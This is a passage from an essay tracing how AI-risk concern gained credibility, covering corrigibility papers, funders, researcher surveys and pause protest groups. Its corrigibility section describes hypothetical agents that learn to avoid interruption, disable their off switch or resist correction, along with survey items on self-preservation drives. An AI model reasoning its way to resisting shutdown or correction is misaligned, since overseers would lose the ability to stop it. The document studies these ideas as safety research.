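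Soares and colleagues concluded that the problem was still unsolved. They had turned a worry about disobedient machines into a set of requirements that mathematicians and computer scientists could try to meet. But the AI in their model didn't resemble the systems most researchers were building, so the paper mainly interested people who already took AI risk seriously.

#### "Safely Interruptible Agents"

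The following year Armstrong worked on the problem with Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind. Both had attended the Puerto Rico conference. Their paper *Safely Interruptible Agents* studied reinforcement learning, a widely used method in which an AI learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards.

One of their examples is a warehouse robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and whenever it does, someone has to shut down the robot and bring it inside. The average reward for carrying a box falls to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors and sort, which its owners didn't intend when they brought it in to keep it dry.

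Orseau and Armstrong showed that some learning methods avoid the problem. After each action, Q-learning estimates how much future reward the robot could get if it took the best available action next. Sarsa instead bases its estimate on the action the robot actually takes next. If a human forces the robot to stop, the forced action affects Sarsa's estimate but not Q-learning's. Under certain conditions, Q-learning can therefore learn the original task despite repeated interruptions, and a small change lets Sarsa do the same. One condition is that the interruptions leave the robot enough opportunities to explore.

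This result applied to algorithms that machine-learning researchers already used, and one of its authors worked at a leading AI company. But it addressed a narrower problem than Omohundro's. Orseau and Armstrong assumed the designers had chosen the right rewards, and asked only how to stop interruptions from distorting what the AI learned. They also proved that even an ideal learning agent could be safely interruptible, and offered this as a counterexample to the concern that a superintelligent AI might resist shutdown.

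Armstrong's two affiliations were useful, as the different presentations of the work show. The paper listed him under both Oxford and MIRI. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) called the work a new angle on corrigibility, while Oxford University's article, Pickles's *How Oxford and Google DeepMind are making artificial intelligence safer*, introduced Armstrong as an Oxford fellow working with Google DeepMind. MIRI (2016) also listed press coverage by BBC News, *Newsweek* and others, and described much of it as hyperbolic.

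#### "The Off-Switch Game"

Later in 2016, a Berkeley group that included Russell tried a different approach. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked what would happen if a robot's goal was to do what a human wanted, but it was unsure what that was. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose an action and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

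Suppose the robot thinks that there is a 60 percent chance that its action is worth 10 to the human and a 40 percent chance that it is worth −10. Acting immediately is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the human knows which case is true and decides correctly, the robot will carry out only good actions, so letting the human decide is worth

0.6 × 10 = 6.

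The robot therefore has a reason to leave its off switch alone. If the human switches it off, it has avoided a mistake.

The result depends on the human's judgment. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, letting the human decide is worth 6 − 10e. When e is above 0.4, this is less than 2, and the robot would do better to act without permission. A robot that is certain its action is good has no reason to wait for a human who might make a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

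They also acknowledged that very uncertain robots would be less useful, and that a robot with another way to learn what people want might disable its off switch, find out, and then decide for itself.

MIRI's paper had already raised a related objection. Soares and colleagues imagined an AI that has to learn what satisfies people and maximize their inner satisfaction. It might discover that drugs work well, and would then resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. This AI is uncertain about what satisfies people, but not about whether satisfaction is the right thing to maximize. The off-switch game avoids this problem by assuming that the robot has the right idea of what it is trying to learn. The two results are therefore compatible, and uncertainty helps only if the designers have made the AI uncertain about the right things.

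Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cited Omohundro's argument, described their model as similar in spirit to the one by Soares and colleagues, and called Orseau and Armstrong's results complementary to their own. They opened their paper with a 1951 radio lecture in which Alan Turing imagined "turning off the power at strategic moments". They presented their robot as an extension of the standard theory of rational agents, so a computer scientist could find the problem interesting without having heard of LessWrong.

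Researchers kept developing both approaches. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restated the Berkeley model in more general terms. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) found that, when humans are not fully rational, an AI will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what they want. Nayebi (2026) still used the five requirements from *Corrigibility* in a paper for another AAAI workshop.

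This example fits a division of labor well. Omohundro supplied the basic argument, MIRI and Oxford made the problem precise, and researchers at DeepMind and Berkeley connected it to mainstream AI. But the contributions don't divide neatly between a subculture that had ideas and academics who publicized them. Omohundro had been a professor, and the academics did much of the mathematics. We can't conclude from citations that Russell's group would have missed the problem without MIRI, since the group could have started from Omohundro or Turing.

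### How one funder changed its mind

GiveWell's changing view of AI risk is a useful case because there are records of it from 2010 onward. In May 2012, GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky posted a long critique of the Singularity Institute on LessWrong, *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012). He thought that the Institute's main claims were wrong and badly argued, that its work might increase the risk, and that its staff might not be up to the job. He also rejected the argument that the Institute deserved support because even a small chance of saving humanity would be worth a great deal.

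One of the main disagreements was about "tool" AI. A tool answers questions or suggests plans, as a map program does, and leaves people to act on them. Karnofsky thought this option was safer and that the Institute had neglected it. In the comments under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Yudkowsky replied that designing a tool correctly would not be much easier. Another commenter, who managed computer systems, pointed out that people tend to turn reliable tools into agents to save themselves work.

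The Institute accepted much of the criticism of its management. Muehlhauser, by then its executive director, agreed that it had been poorly organized and had not answered some objections in clear writing. Yudkowsky admitted, "I didn't have the ability to run this organization". One commenter suggested that having staff with academic publications would bring "gigantic benefits", because journalists would start to treat them as experts.

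The Institute became more conventional over the next year. It sold the "Singularity" brand and announced in April 2013 that it would do less public outreach and more mathematical research. *Corrigibility* was one result of this shift. Karnofsky's critique may have encouraged these changes, although Muehlhauser said improvements were already under way.

GiveWell meanwhile wanted to know why mainstream computer scientists had paid so little attention to the arguments. In early 2014 it interviewed three of them, including Russell, and then sent people to the Puerto Rico conference. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), a report for its Open Philanthropy project, concluded that the risk was plausible and worth preparing for. It recommended *Superintelligence* and credited Yudkowsky and Bostrom as the first, as far as GiveWell knew, to make several of the arguments.

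The open letter was one reason GiveWell became more concerned about AI risk. GiveWell wasn't sure whether the signers believed that losing control of AI was a serious problem. It thought that if they did, others should take the problem more seriously. If they didn't, they had signed without thinking much about it, which was worrying because they were best placed to study the question. The letter would therefore have increased GiveWell's concern either way. But the researchers' lack of thought about the problem would have been just as worrying if they had never signed anything, so their support may have mattered less than it first appears. AI had also improved a good deal since 2012, which could have changed GiveWell's view without help from either group.

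Open Philanthropy had learned about AI risk from the subculture, but its grants show that by 2016 it trusted academics more. In August of that year it gave $5.6 million to Russell's new Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, about eleven times the $500,000 it gave to MIRI.

### What AI researchers thought

Scott Alexander, who became interested in AI risk around 2007, remembered how the reasons for dismissing it changed. At first, skeptics told people who worried about it to come back when anyone other than "random Internet crackpots" agreed with them. After Hawking, Musk and Bill Gates expressed concern, skeptics said that no real AI expert shared it. Alexander answered with a list of experts, including Russell, Legg, Omohundro and the reinforcement-learning pioneer Richard Sutton.

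If this memory is accurate, credentials mattered a great deal, since critics kept asking for better ones. It also suggests that each new group of supporters satisfied some people while others raised the standard. But Alexander was a supporter and chose the examples himself, and the list mixes different views. It included anyone prominent who either expected machines to overtake humans soon or thought this would be very dangerous. Hans Moravec, for instance, looked forward to intelligent robots as humanity's heirs.

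Alexander also quotes Russell as saying that senior researchers who had never publicly expressed concern were privately coming to think that the field should take the issue very seriously. Nobody can check how many there were, but Russell, as an eminent colleague, was more likely than Yudkowsky to hear this from them.

Many AI researchers remained unconvinced. Andrew Ng, who had worked at Google and Baidu, compared worrying about dangerous AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In September 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni published an article in *MIT Technology Review* arguing that experts did not see superintelligent AI as a threat. Etzioni had surveyed AI researchers to counter a survey that Bostrom had used.

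That earlier survey, by Vincent Müller and Bostrom, had found that AI researchers on average gave a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by 2040 and a 90 percent chance by 2075. People who took the idea seriously may have been more likely to respond. Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, replied to Etzioni in November. They argued that Bostrom's case did not depend on superintelligence arriving soon, and that its strength was explaining why such an AI could be very harmful and why people should start preparing early. They also cited Wiener's 1960 article, which let them trace the concern to a famous scientist instead of an internet forum.

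By 2016, established academics disagreed in public about AI risk, and a researcher could hold either view without leaving the profession. This was a large change from 2007, but academics were still far from agreeing that the danger was real.

### Two groups or one?

The people and organizations in this history often belonged to both sides.

| Person or organization | Link to the subculture | Link to established institutions |
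|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom | Published Yudkowsky's work | Professor at Oxford |
| Stuart Armstrong | Researcher at MIRI | Fellow at Oxford, wrote with a DeepMind researcher |
| Shane Legg | Won a Singularity Institute prize | Co-founded DeepMind, helped organize Puerto Rico |
| Luke Muehlhauser | Ran MIRI | Research analyst at GiveWell by 2015 |
| Jaan Tallinn | Early funder | Helped fund the Puerto Rico conference |
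| Open Philanthropy | Funded MIRI | Funded Russell's center at Berkeley |

Bostrom is the hardest person to assign to either group. His Oxford post makes him one of the academics, but he developed the central arguments alongside Yudkowsky for more than a decade, and MIRI wrote of a "Bostrom-Yudkowsky tradition". How important the academics look therefore depends heavily on whether *Superintelligence* counts as an academic contribution or a product of the subculture.

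These connections made it easier to pass on ideas, money and people, although they also made contrast less likely.

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), a study by outside researchers, examines four parts of the community that resulted: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. Ahmed and colleagues argue that people interested in effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), the long-term future and threats to human survival have merged into a single "epistemic community" with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Its members work in companies, universities and policy organizations, which gives them a continuing influence on debates about AI.

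*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the study as an ethnography and highlights its findings that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation, and that its close networks and shared jargon could lead members to think too much alike. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes a similar criticism, arguing that these researchers escaped academia's baggage by building their own intellectual world, but perhaps lost some of academia's strengths.

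Ahmed and colleagues mainly studied how the community works and spreads its ideas. They didn't measure whether the subculture or the academics made AI risk more credible to outsiders, and much of their study concerns the 2020s, when the field had far more money. But they describe a single community, which makes it harder to credit either group separately. In their account, a typical student reads *Superintelligence* in a university club, follows debates on online forums and then takes a job at an AI company. Bostrom's book, the forums and the university all helped to recruit that student.

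## Would AI risk have gained credibility with only one of the two?

The subculture and the academics clearly worked together, but this doesn't show that either needed the other. That depends on what would have happened without one of them. There are five main possibilities, and we would expect different evidence for each.

| Account | What it claims | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Complementarity | Each group achieved more because the other existed | Academics' warnings had more effect once there was a subculture |
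| Academics anyway | Professors would have made the subject respectable at about the same time without the subculture | Professors reached the argument by themselves and built a field on it |
| Subculture enough | AI researchers would have accepted the subculture's arguments without help from professors | AI researchers took the subculture seriously before famous academics did |
| Delay | Professors would have taken up the subject sooner without the subculture | Interested researchers stayed away because of the association |
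| AI progress | Opinion would have moved about as far without either group | Concern rose and fell with what researchers expected of AI |

Some of these accounts can be true together. For example, the subculture might have put off AI researchers in 2005 and still given Russell something to build on in 2014. The accounts differ most about the years up to 2016, when AI was far weaker than it is now and the subject first became respectable. AI is now so capable that almost any of them would predict widespread concern by 2026.

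### The limits of a single case

AI risk has only one history, and the two groups in it were not independent. This makes records of their cooperation weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose you start out thinking that complementarity and "academics anyway" are equally likely, and then learn that Russell's group at Berkeley cited MIRI. If the groups were complementary, a citation was very likely, say 90 percent. But academics who would have found the problem anyway would still cite earlier papers about it, so on that account the chance might be 50 percent. The probability of complementarity rises from 50 percent to

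0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 64 percent.

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why even many citations can fail to settle the question. Evidence is more useful when it is likely under one account and unlikely under the others.

Most of the testimony also comes from people with a stake in the answer. Transformer, which has interviewed several researchers about the reputation of AI safety, gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Coefficient Giving has also put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. People inside the movement have more reason to exaggerate how much it mattered than how badly others thought of it, although supporters of an idea that later caught on may enjoy remembering it as universally ridiculed.

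### Turing, Wiener and Good

The main point in favor of the view that academics would have raised AI risk anyway is that three eminent mathematicians did so decades before the subculture existed. Alan Turing argued in 1950 that machines might one day think, and in 1951 imagined having to switch them off. Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that people might not be able to stop a fast machine in time, so they should be sure that the purpose they gave it was the one they really wanted. I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that the first "ultraintelligent" machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

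Wiener's warning is close to the one Russell gave half a century later. A famous scientist had made the argument early, but nobody founded an organization to work on it until 2000.

*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023) attributes this to early writers having neither a formal framework for their claims nor observations to support them. Turing admitted as much about his own views on thinking machines. In the 2000s, Yudkowsky and Bostrom began to analyze advanced AI with decision theory, treating it as an agent that picks whichever action has the best expected result. AI researchers were increasingly describing their own systems this way.

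This can't be the whole explanation, because the basic mathematics was not new. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had set out the theory of expected utility in the 1940s, so Wiener or Good could have used it.

Another reason is that nobody made the problem their job. Turing died in 1954 and Wiener in 1964, and Good was mainly a statistician. They had the high status that Frickel and Gross consider important for a new movement in science, but they didn't create the jobs, funding or meeting places that would have let younger people follow them. The Singularity Institute and LessWrong later provided all three on a small scale.

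AI was also too weak for the danger to seem urgent, which probably discouraged academics. But it was still weak when the Singularity Institute found its first donors and recruits, years before deep learning took over the field. Nobody had started a similar organization during AI's commercial boom in the 1980s, so something besides the quality of AI must have changed by 2000. The internet is an obvious candidate, since it let a few scattered enthusiasts find each other and made some of their later donors rich. If so, another group might have formed without Yudkowsky's writing, but it would probably have been another subculture rather than a university department.

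The astronomer Martin Rees is a useful test of whether academics would have taken up AI risk anyway, because he was already worried about human survival. In 1993 Vernor Vinge, a mathematics professor who also wrote science fiction, warned that superhuman AI might lead to the "physical extinction of the human race". The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected much the same technology to turn out well. According to Burden and colleagues, Rees's book *Our Final Century* placed both men "at the very edge (or even beyond)" of the visionary fringe, and compared belief in a coming singularity to belief in the Rapture, when some Christians expect to be taken up to heaven.

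Rees was a distinguished scientist concerned about extinction, the kind of person most likely to take up AI risk unprompted in the early 2000s. Twenty years later, Rees co-edited the book in which Burden and colleagues published their history. We can't tell from this what changed Rees's mind, or how far it changed, but it suggests that concern about extinction and a distinguished career had not been enough to make a scientist take up AI risk.

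Bostrom is the best example for the view that academics would have taken up AI risk without Yudkowsky. He was writing about superintelligence at Oxford in the early 2000s, and he might well have gone on to write *Superintelligence* anyway. But it would have been a different book, and it's less clear whether it would have had an audience already interested in the subject.

### The subculture before 2014

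The subculture alone had little standing with AI researchers. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, a paper on a poll from 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom (2025) wrote that some people ignored the risks of superintelligent AI or considered them science fiction. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics had dismissed the community worried about such risks as "very fringe".

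The subculture was much better at winning over individuals, especially those who didn't yet have careers to protect. Many prominent safety researchers credit Yudkowsky's writing, including his Harry Potter fan fiction, with helping them decide to enter the field. Such recruits could eventually have given the subculture credentialed members. But a student who read LessWrong in 2009 would usually have needed a decade or more to become a senior researcher, so this route was too slow to explain the change by 2015.

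Another test of how far the subculture's ideas spread is whether AI experts know them. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people, mostly academic AI researchers, about four concepts from AI safety.

| Concept | Meaning | Know it well or fairly well | Have at most heard of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Getting AI to pursue human values and interests | 47% | 33% |
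| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI as it becomes more capable than people | 23% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | AIs with different goals seek the same things, such as survival | 21% | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | AI should do what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 8% | 77% |

The fewest experts knew of coherent extrapolated volition, which is Yudkowsky's own idea. It is also the most specialized of the four ideas, which could explain the result without any prejudice against its source. Experts also have gaps in their own field, since 41 percent had at most heard of Markov random fields, a standard topic in machine learning.

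Yet 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so most of these experts took the subject seriously without having learned the subculture's vocabulary. They may still have picked up its arguments. About half agreed that advanced AI would develop drives toward self-preservation and control, which is roughly what "instrumental convergence" means, although only a fifth knew the term at all well.

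Field suggests that skepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think that others overstate catastrophic risk, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in that opinion. People who are already worried also have more reason to read about the subject. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the AI safety fellowship that supported the survey, and a few people who know all the terms and are very worried can produce much of a correlation that small.

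The survey's other weakness is its low response rate of about 10 percent. People interested in AI safety may have been more likely to answer, in which case the true level of familiarity is even lower.

### Does the messenger matter?

AI researchers' response to the argument for AI risk seems to have depended on who made it, which suggests that the subculture could not have succeeded alone. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, run by the research group AI Impacts. The survey summarized Russell's version of the problem, which is that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want", and 54 percent of those asked called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But when the survey asked about "people's concerns" over future risks from AI, 55 percent attributed them largely or almost entirely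 to misunderstandings of AI research.

Many AI researchers, then, seem to respect the argument when it is put in a colleague's words, while thinking that most people who worry about AI are confused. The comparison is loose, because "people's concerns" could mean anything from unemployment to killer robots, and the two questions went to different random subsets of researchers. Vael Gates's interviews with about 100 AI experts in 2022 support the same conclusion more directly. Gates found that machine-learning researchers preferred more technical, less philosophical texts written for them by others in their field. LessWrong in 2009 offered mostly philosophical writing by people outside that field.

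Field ran an experiment to try to test the effect of different messengers. Each participant read one of four texts: a piece by Russell, Bill Joy's essay on dangerous technologies, an account of rapid AI progress by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or an ordinary news story about AI. Readers found Russell's the most convincing, but none of the texts clearly changed anyone's opinions. Only 87 people got that far, about 22 per text. Comparing two groups that small would, more often than not, miss a difference below about 0.6 standard deviations, four times the flank effect that Simpson and colleagues found. The experiment also left out the most useful comparison, since none of the texts was by Yudkowsky.

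### Did the subculture drive academics away?

On the delay account, AI researchers would have taken up the subject sooner if its first champions had been less strange. The association did make some of them uncomfortable. Naomi Saphra, an AI researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that academics were as wary of the community as they would be of a stranger hoping to convert them to a religion. Krueger wrote on LessWrong that some of the forum's unsupported claims led established researchers to think its members were on "mount stupid", meaning most confident when they knew least.

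Academics also had better reasons for their doubts than snobbery. In a 2023 post, Krueger listed the reasons safety researchers outside universities gave for not publishing in the usual machine-learning venues: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write such papers, and they were too busy. Transformer reports that researchers who study language processing complain about newcomers from AI safety who ignore earlier work and rediscover its methods. A group of researchers writing about "scheming", or deception by AI systems, warned that a small, close-knit community might see what it expected to see, as researchers who tried to teach sign language to apes did in the 1970s.

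The insularity had advantages, including speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organization Apollo Research, pointed out that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time in AI. But the insularity hurt the community's credibility with other scientists, because outsiders had no simple way to tell which of its results were sound and the community gave them few chances to check.

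Most of these complaints concern the 2020s, long after the academics had started working on AI risk. They show that researchers disliked the subculture, but not that it delayed them. To show delay, we would need examples of people who would have worked on AI risk on their own but stayed away because of the subculture. Neither Saphra nor Krueger describes such a person, though some may well exist, since someone who drops a subject to protect a career has no reason to announce it.

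The idea would also have been embarrassing without LessWrong. Rees's comparison with the Rapture was about Vinge and Kurzweil. One expert in Field's survey dismissed a reading because its extrapolation from growth in computing smelled of "the same bullshit thinking that Kurzweil used in his books". Without the Singularity Institute, academics who wanted to avoid being linked with prophets of the singularity would have had the same problem with Kurzweil, who was much better known.

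#### The TESCREAL critique

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for research on bias in AI, and the philosopher Émile Torres have made a broader case against the subculture. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism (the kind practiced on LessWrong), effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres trace these movements to twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that the same ideas drive the race to build general AI, and that talk of safety and benefiting humanity helps AI developers avoid responsibility for the harm their systems already do.

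Defenders of these movements have replied that the label lumps together people who disagree, including some who want to build superintelligent AI quickly and others who want to ban it. They also object that an idea's history doesn't show whether it is true. This second objection is right about the danger itself. Wiener reached much the same conclusion about that danger in 1960 by thinking about how machines carry out instructions. The objection is weaker against the charge about responsibility, which concerns what companies and their funders do.

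Gebru and Torres's critique is mainly an example of assimilation. It puts the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, the internet forum LessWrong and the heads of AI companies into one category and discredits them together, so readers who accept it would trust Bostrom less because of LessWrong. The critique was published in the 2020s, so it can't have delayed AI risk in gaining credibility before 2014, but it suggests that the association still hurts the academics' credibility with people who study AI's present harms.

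A contrast effect would have made Russell or Bostrom look reasonable beside Yudkowsky. Saphra and Krueger describe the opposite, in which the early enthusiasts' reputation spread to the whole subject. Field's experiment can't detect a contrast effect because each person read only one text.

### Was it just progress in AI?

If researchers changed their minds because AI improved, their concern should have grown fastest when they came to expect human-level machines sooner. The AI Impacts surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023 measured both their concern and when they expected such machines.

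| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year by which researchers gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Median probability of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Share who wanted society to give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

The timing does not fit a simple version of this account. From 2016 to 2022, the expected date moved by one year, but the share of researchers who wanted safety to get more priority rose by 19 points (rough 95 percent interval 10 to 28). In the year after ChatGPT came out, the expected date moved 13 years closer, but that share rose by only 2 points (interval −4 to 8). The share who put at least a 10 percent chance on an extremely bad outcome fell from 48 to 38 percent.

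The account could still be right. Researchers may have reacted to what AI could already do, such as beating the world champion at Go, without changing their forecasts. The question also asked about priority relative to the current level, so if safety research grew between 2022 and 2023, someone who gave the same answer in both years wanted more of it in 2023. Different people also answered each survey, and the field had expanded enormously since 2016. Still, the largest measured change happened while researchers' expectations of AI stayed nearly the same, so people making arguments may have contributed to it.

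These surveys can't show whose arguments influenced researchers. They also began in 2016, after *Superintelligence* and the Puerto Rico conference, so they missed the years when the subject first became respectable. And researchers can want more safety research without fearing extinction. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" The headline on its summary, Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, gives the answer "Our survey suggests not". Researchers may rate the danger as serious when a survey describes it, but think first of other worries when asked an open question.

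Since then, progress in AI has probably become the strongest influence on the credibility of AI risk. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) writes that AI systems designing better AI systems was always an "abstract, futuristic idea – until recently", and credits the change to what today's AI can do in programming, mathematics and research. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports that many leading researchers now expect AI to transform the world more than any earlier technology did, because it could automate AI research itself. Good made this argument in 1965, but most of the profession didn't take it seriously until machines could write software. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers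 favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

Even so, the people giving the warnings often come from the community that formed earlier. In September 2026, leading AI pioneers backed a warning from Paul Christiano, an Anthropic researcher who had founded the Alignment Research Center. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. Progress in AI explains why the pioneers took this seriously, but not why someone had already spent years working on the problem.

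### The case for complementarity

Comparing Wiener with Russell is the closest thing to a test of complementarity. Both were distinguished and gave similar warnings. Wiener's article led to no new organization in the next 40 years. Within three years of Russell's 2014 article, the field had the open letter, Musk's research grants and the new center at Berkeley.

AI was far more advanced in 2014, so the comparison can't separate the subculture's influence from the effect of progress in AI. But we can trace the subculture's contribution to the academics more closely in one case. GiveWell first learned about AI risk from the subculture, and its Open Philanthropy project later gave Russell's center a large grant. GiveWell would have had no obvious reason to look into the subject in 2010 without the subculture, and it might not have trusted anyone enough to give them that much money if academics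 like Russell hadn't been involved. If "academics anyway" were true, we wouldn't expect a funder to learn about the danger from an internet forum, so this link is better evidence than a citation.

The link is less clear for AI researchers. The subculture gave them some problems to work on, such as how to build an AI that doesn't resist being switched off, and helped bring them together in Puerto Rico. But it also embarrassed them, which gave them a reason to keep their distance. The two groups were complementary only if the help outweighed the embarrassment. That seems more likely than not, since researchers had ignored the problem for decades before the subculture existed.

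The percentages below are judgments, and they don't add up to 100 because more than one claim can be true. "Respectable" means an AI researcher could work on AI risk without damaging their career.

| Claim | Confidence |
|---|---|
| The groups were complementary in persuading funders by 2016 | 80% |
| The groups were complementary in persuading AI researchers by 2016 | 60% |
| Academics would have made AI risk respectable by 2016 without the subculture | 25% |
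| Academics would have made it respectable by 2026 without the subculture | 90% |
| The subculture would have made it respectable by 2016 without the academics | 5% |
| The association put off some AI researchers | 90% |
| The subculture delayed the academics overall | 20% |
| Progress in AI would have produced about today's level of concern without either group's earlier work | 60% |

New evidence could change the estimate for overall delay more easily than the others. Letters, hiring files and referees' reports from 2005 to 2012 would show whether computer science departments turned away people who wanted to work on AI risk, and whether they cited the Singularity Institute as a reason. If several did, the subculture's later help to the academics would look more like compensation for harm it had done them.

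## Have open campaigners since 2023 helped or harmed the moderates?

Before 2023, people who worried about AI risk mostly wrote, held conferences and looked for donors. Some now demand that governments stop development of the most advanced AI, and a few have broken the law to press that demand. These campaigners resemble the radicals in the flank experiments more closely than the early subculture did, so they are more likely to have a flank effect. The evidence so far is thin, but it shows that violence by individuals has given critics a way to attack the whole movement. It doesn't show a clear gain for the moderates.

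### Three appeals in 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, but no leading lab paused. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes that Bengio and Russell signed the letter, but that Musk was the only AI company leader who did. Some experts thought the letter overstated the danger, while others accepted the danger but disliked the proposed pause.

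Yudkowsky thought the letter asked for too little. A week later in *Time*, he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs and wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. He was describing how states should enforce an international agreement, but critics read his writing as an invitation to violence. According to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, Émile Torres warned in 2025 that members of the community might start talking about military strikes or targeted killings, and mostly blamed Yudkowsky.

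The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, released a much milder statement that May. Its single sentence said that preventing human extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside dangers like pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed it (IT Brew, 2023), including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who all ran companies building the technology.

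| Appeal | Demand | Who backed it |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A pause of at least six months | Bengio, Russell and Musk, but no other leaders of AI companies |
| Yudkowsky's article, March 2023 | An indefinite worldwide halt, enforced by military action if necessary | Its author |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | None, beyond treating the risk as a priority | Hinton, Bengio, Russell and the heads of three leading AI companies |

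People may have signed the May statement simply because signing it didn't commit them to do anything. A chief executive could sign it and carry on building AI. This is a simpler explanation than a flank effect, in which talk of airstrikes in March made one sober sentence seem reasonable by comparison. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* says it was meant to make it easier for people to voice concern about the most severe risks, a purpose that doesn't depend on anyone comparing the signers with Yudkowsky. Bengio and Russell signed both the letter and the statement, so some of the statement's signers had also asked for a pause.

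Well-known professors also endorsed a pause in the letter before there was a protest group demanding one, whereas in the usual account radicals make a demand first. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded the protest group PauseAI in May 2023 and took its name from the letter. PauseAI can't have made the demand respectable for those professors, though it may have done so for people who joined later.

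### Who the campaigners are

The main groups differ in their demands and even more in their methods.

| Group | Demand | Main methods |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | A temporary pause on training the most powerful general AI, backed by a treaty | Lawful protests, petitions, meetings with politicians |
| Stop AI | An end to the development of advanced AI | Civil disobedience |
| ControlAI | Binding rules to prevent superintelligent AI | Lobbying and advertising |
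| MIRI | A treaty halting work toward superintelligence | Books, media appearances, policy proposals |

MIRI's demand is among the most radical, but its methods are conventional. It has moved from mathematical research to public persuasion, and in September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone.

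ControlAI, an offshoot of the AI startup Conjecture, flew a blimp over the British government's AI Safety Summit in 2023 and later persuaded members of both houses of Parliament to sign a statement about extinction risk. It doesn't organize demonstrations.

PauseAI and Stop AI split over whether to break the law. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter had taken part in PauseAI but wanted civil disobedience, and in 2024 they founded Stop AI. Holly Elmore, who runs the separate organization PauseAI US, told Goldman (2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*), "I kicked them out." In February 2025 police arrested three Stop AI protesters who had blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, and that September Reichstadter went on a hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices.

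Stop AI has been openly hostile to other people who worry about AI risk. One of its protesters interrupted an effective altruism conference to insult the speaker and the audience, and another shouted at an event with Bengio. This hostility may have helped the moderates in one way, because nobody who saw it would think Stop AI and Bengio belonged to the same organization.

The protests have grown but are still small. A handful of people attended PauseAI's first protest in 2023, and about 300 joined a London march it organized with other groups in February 2026. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, puts PauseAI's London rally on November 21 at around 1,000, although Anadolu Ajansı's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore* reported only "hundreds". By comparison, about a million people demonstrated in Central Park during the Nuclear Freeze campaign.

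Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026) reports that Wynd Kaufmyn received a 14-day sentence after a conviction connected to an AI protest. In the experiments on scientists who protest, being arrested damaged trust much more than attending a rally did, but those scientists were in a respected profession to begin with. Nobody has repeated the comparison with a retirement-age protester who claims no special expertise, and a 69-year-old going to jail may win sympathy instead.

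### The lockdown at OpenAI

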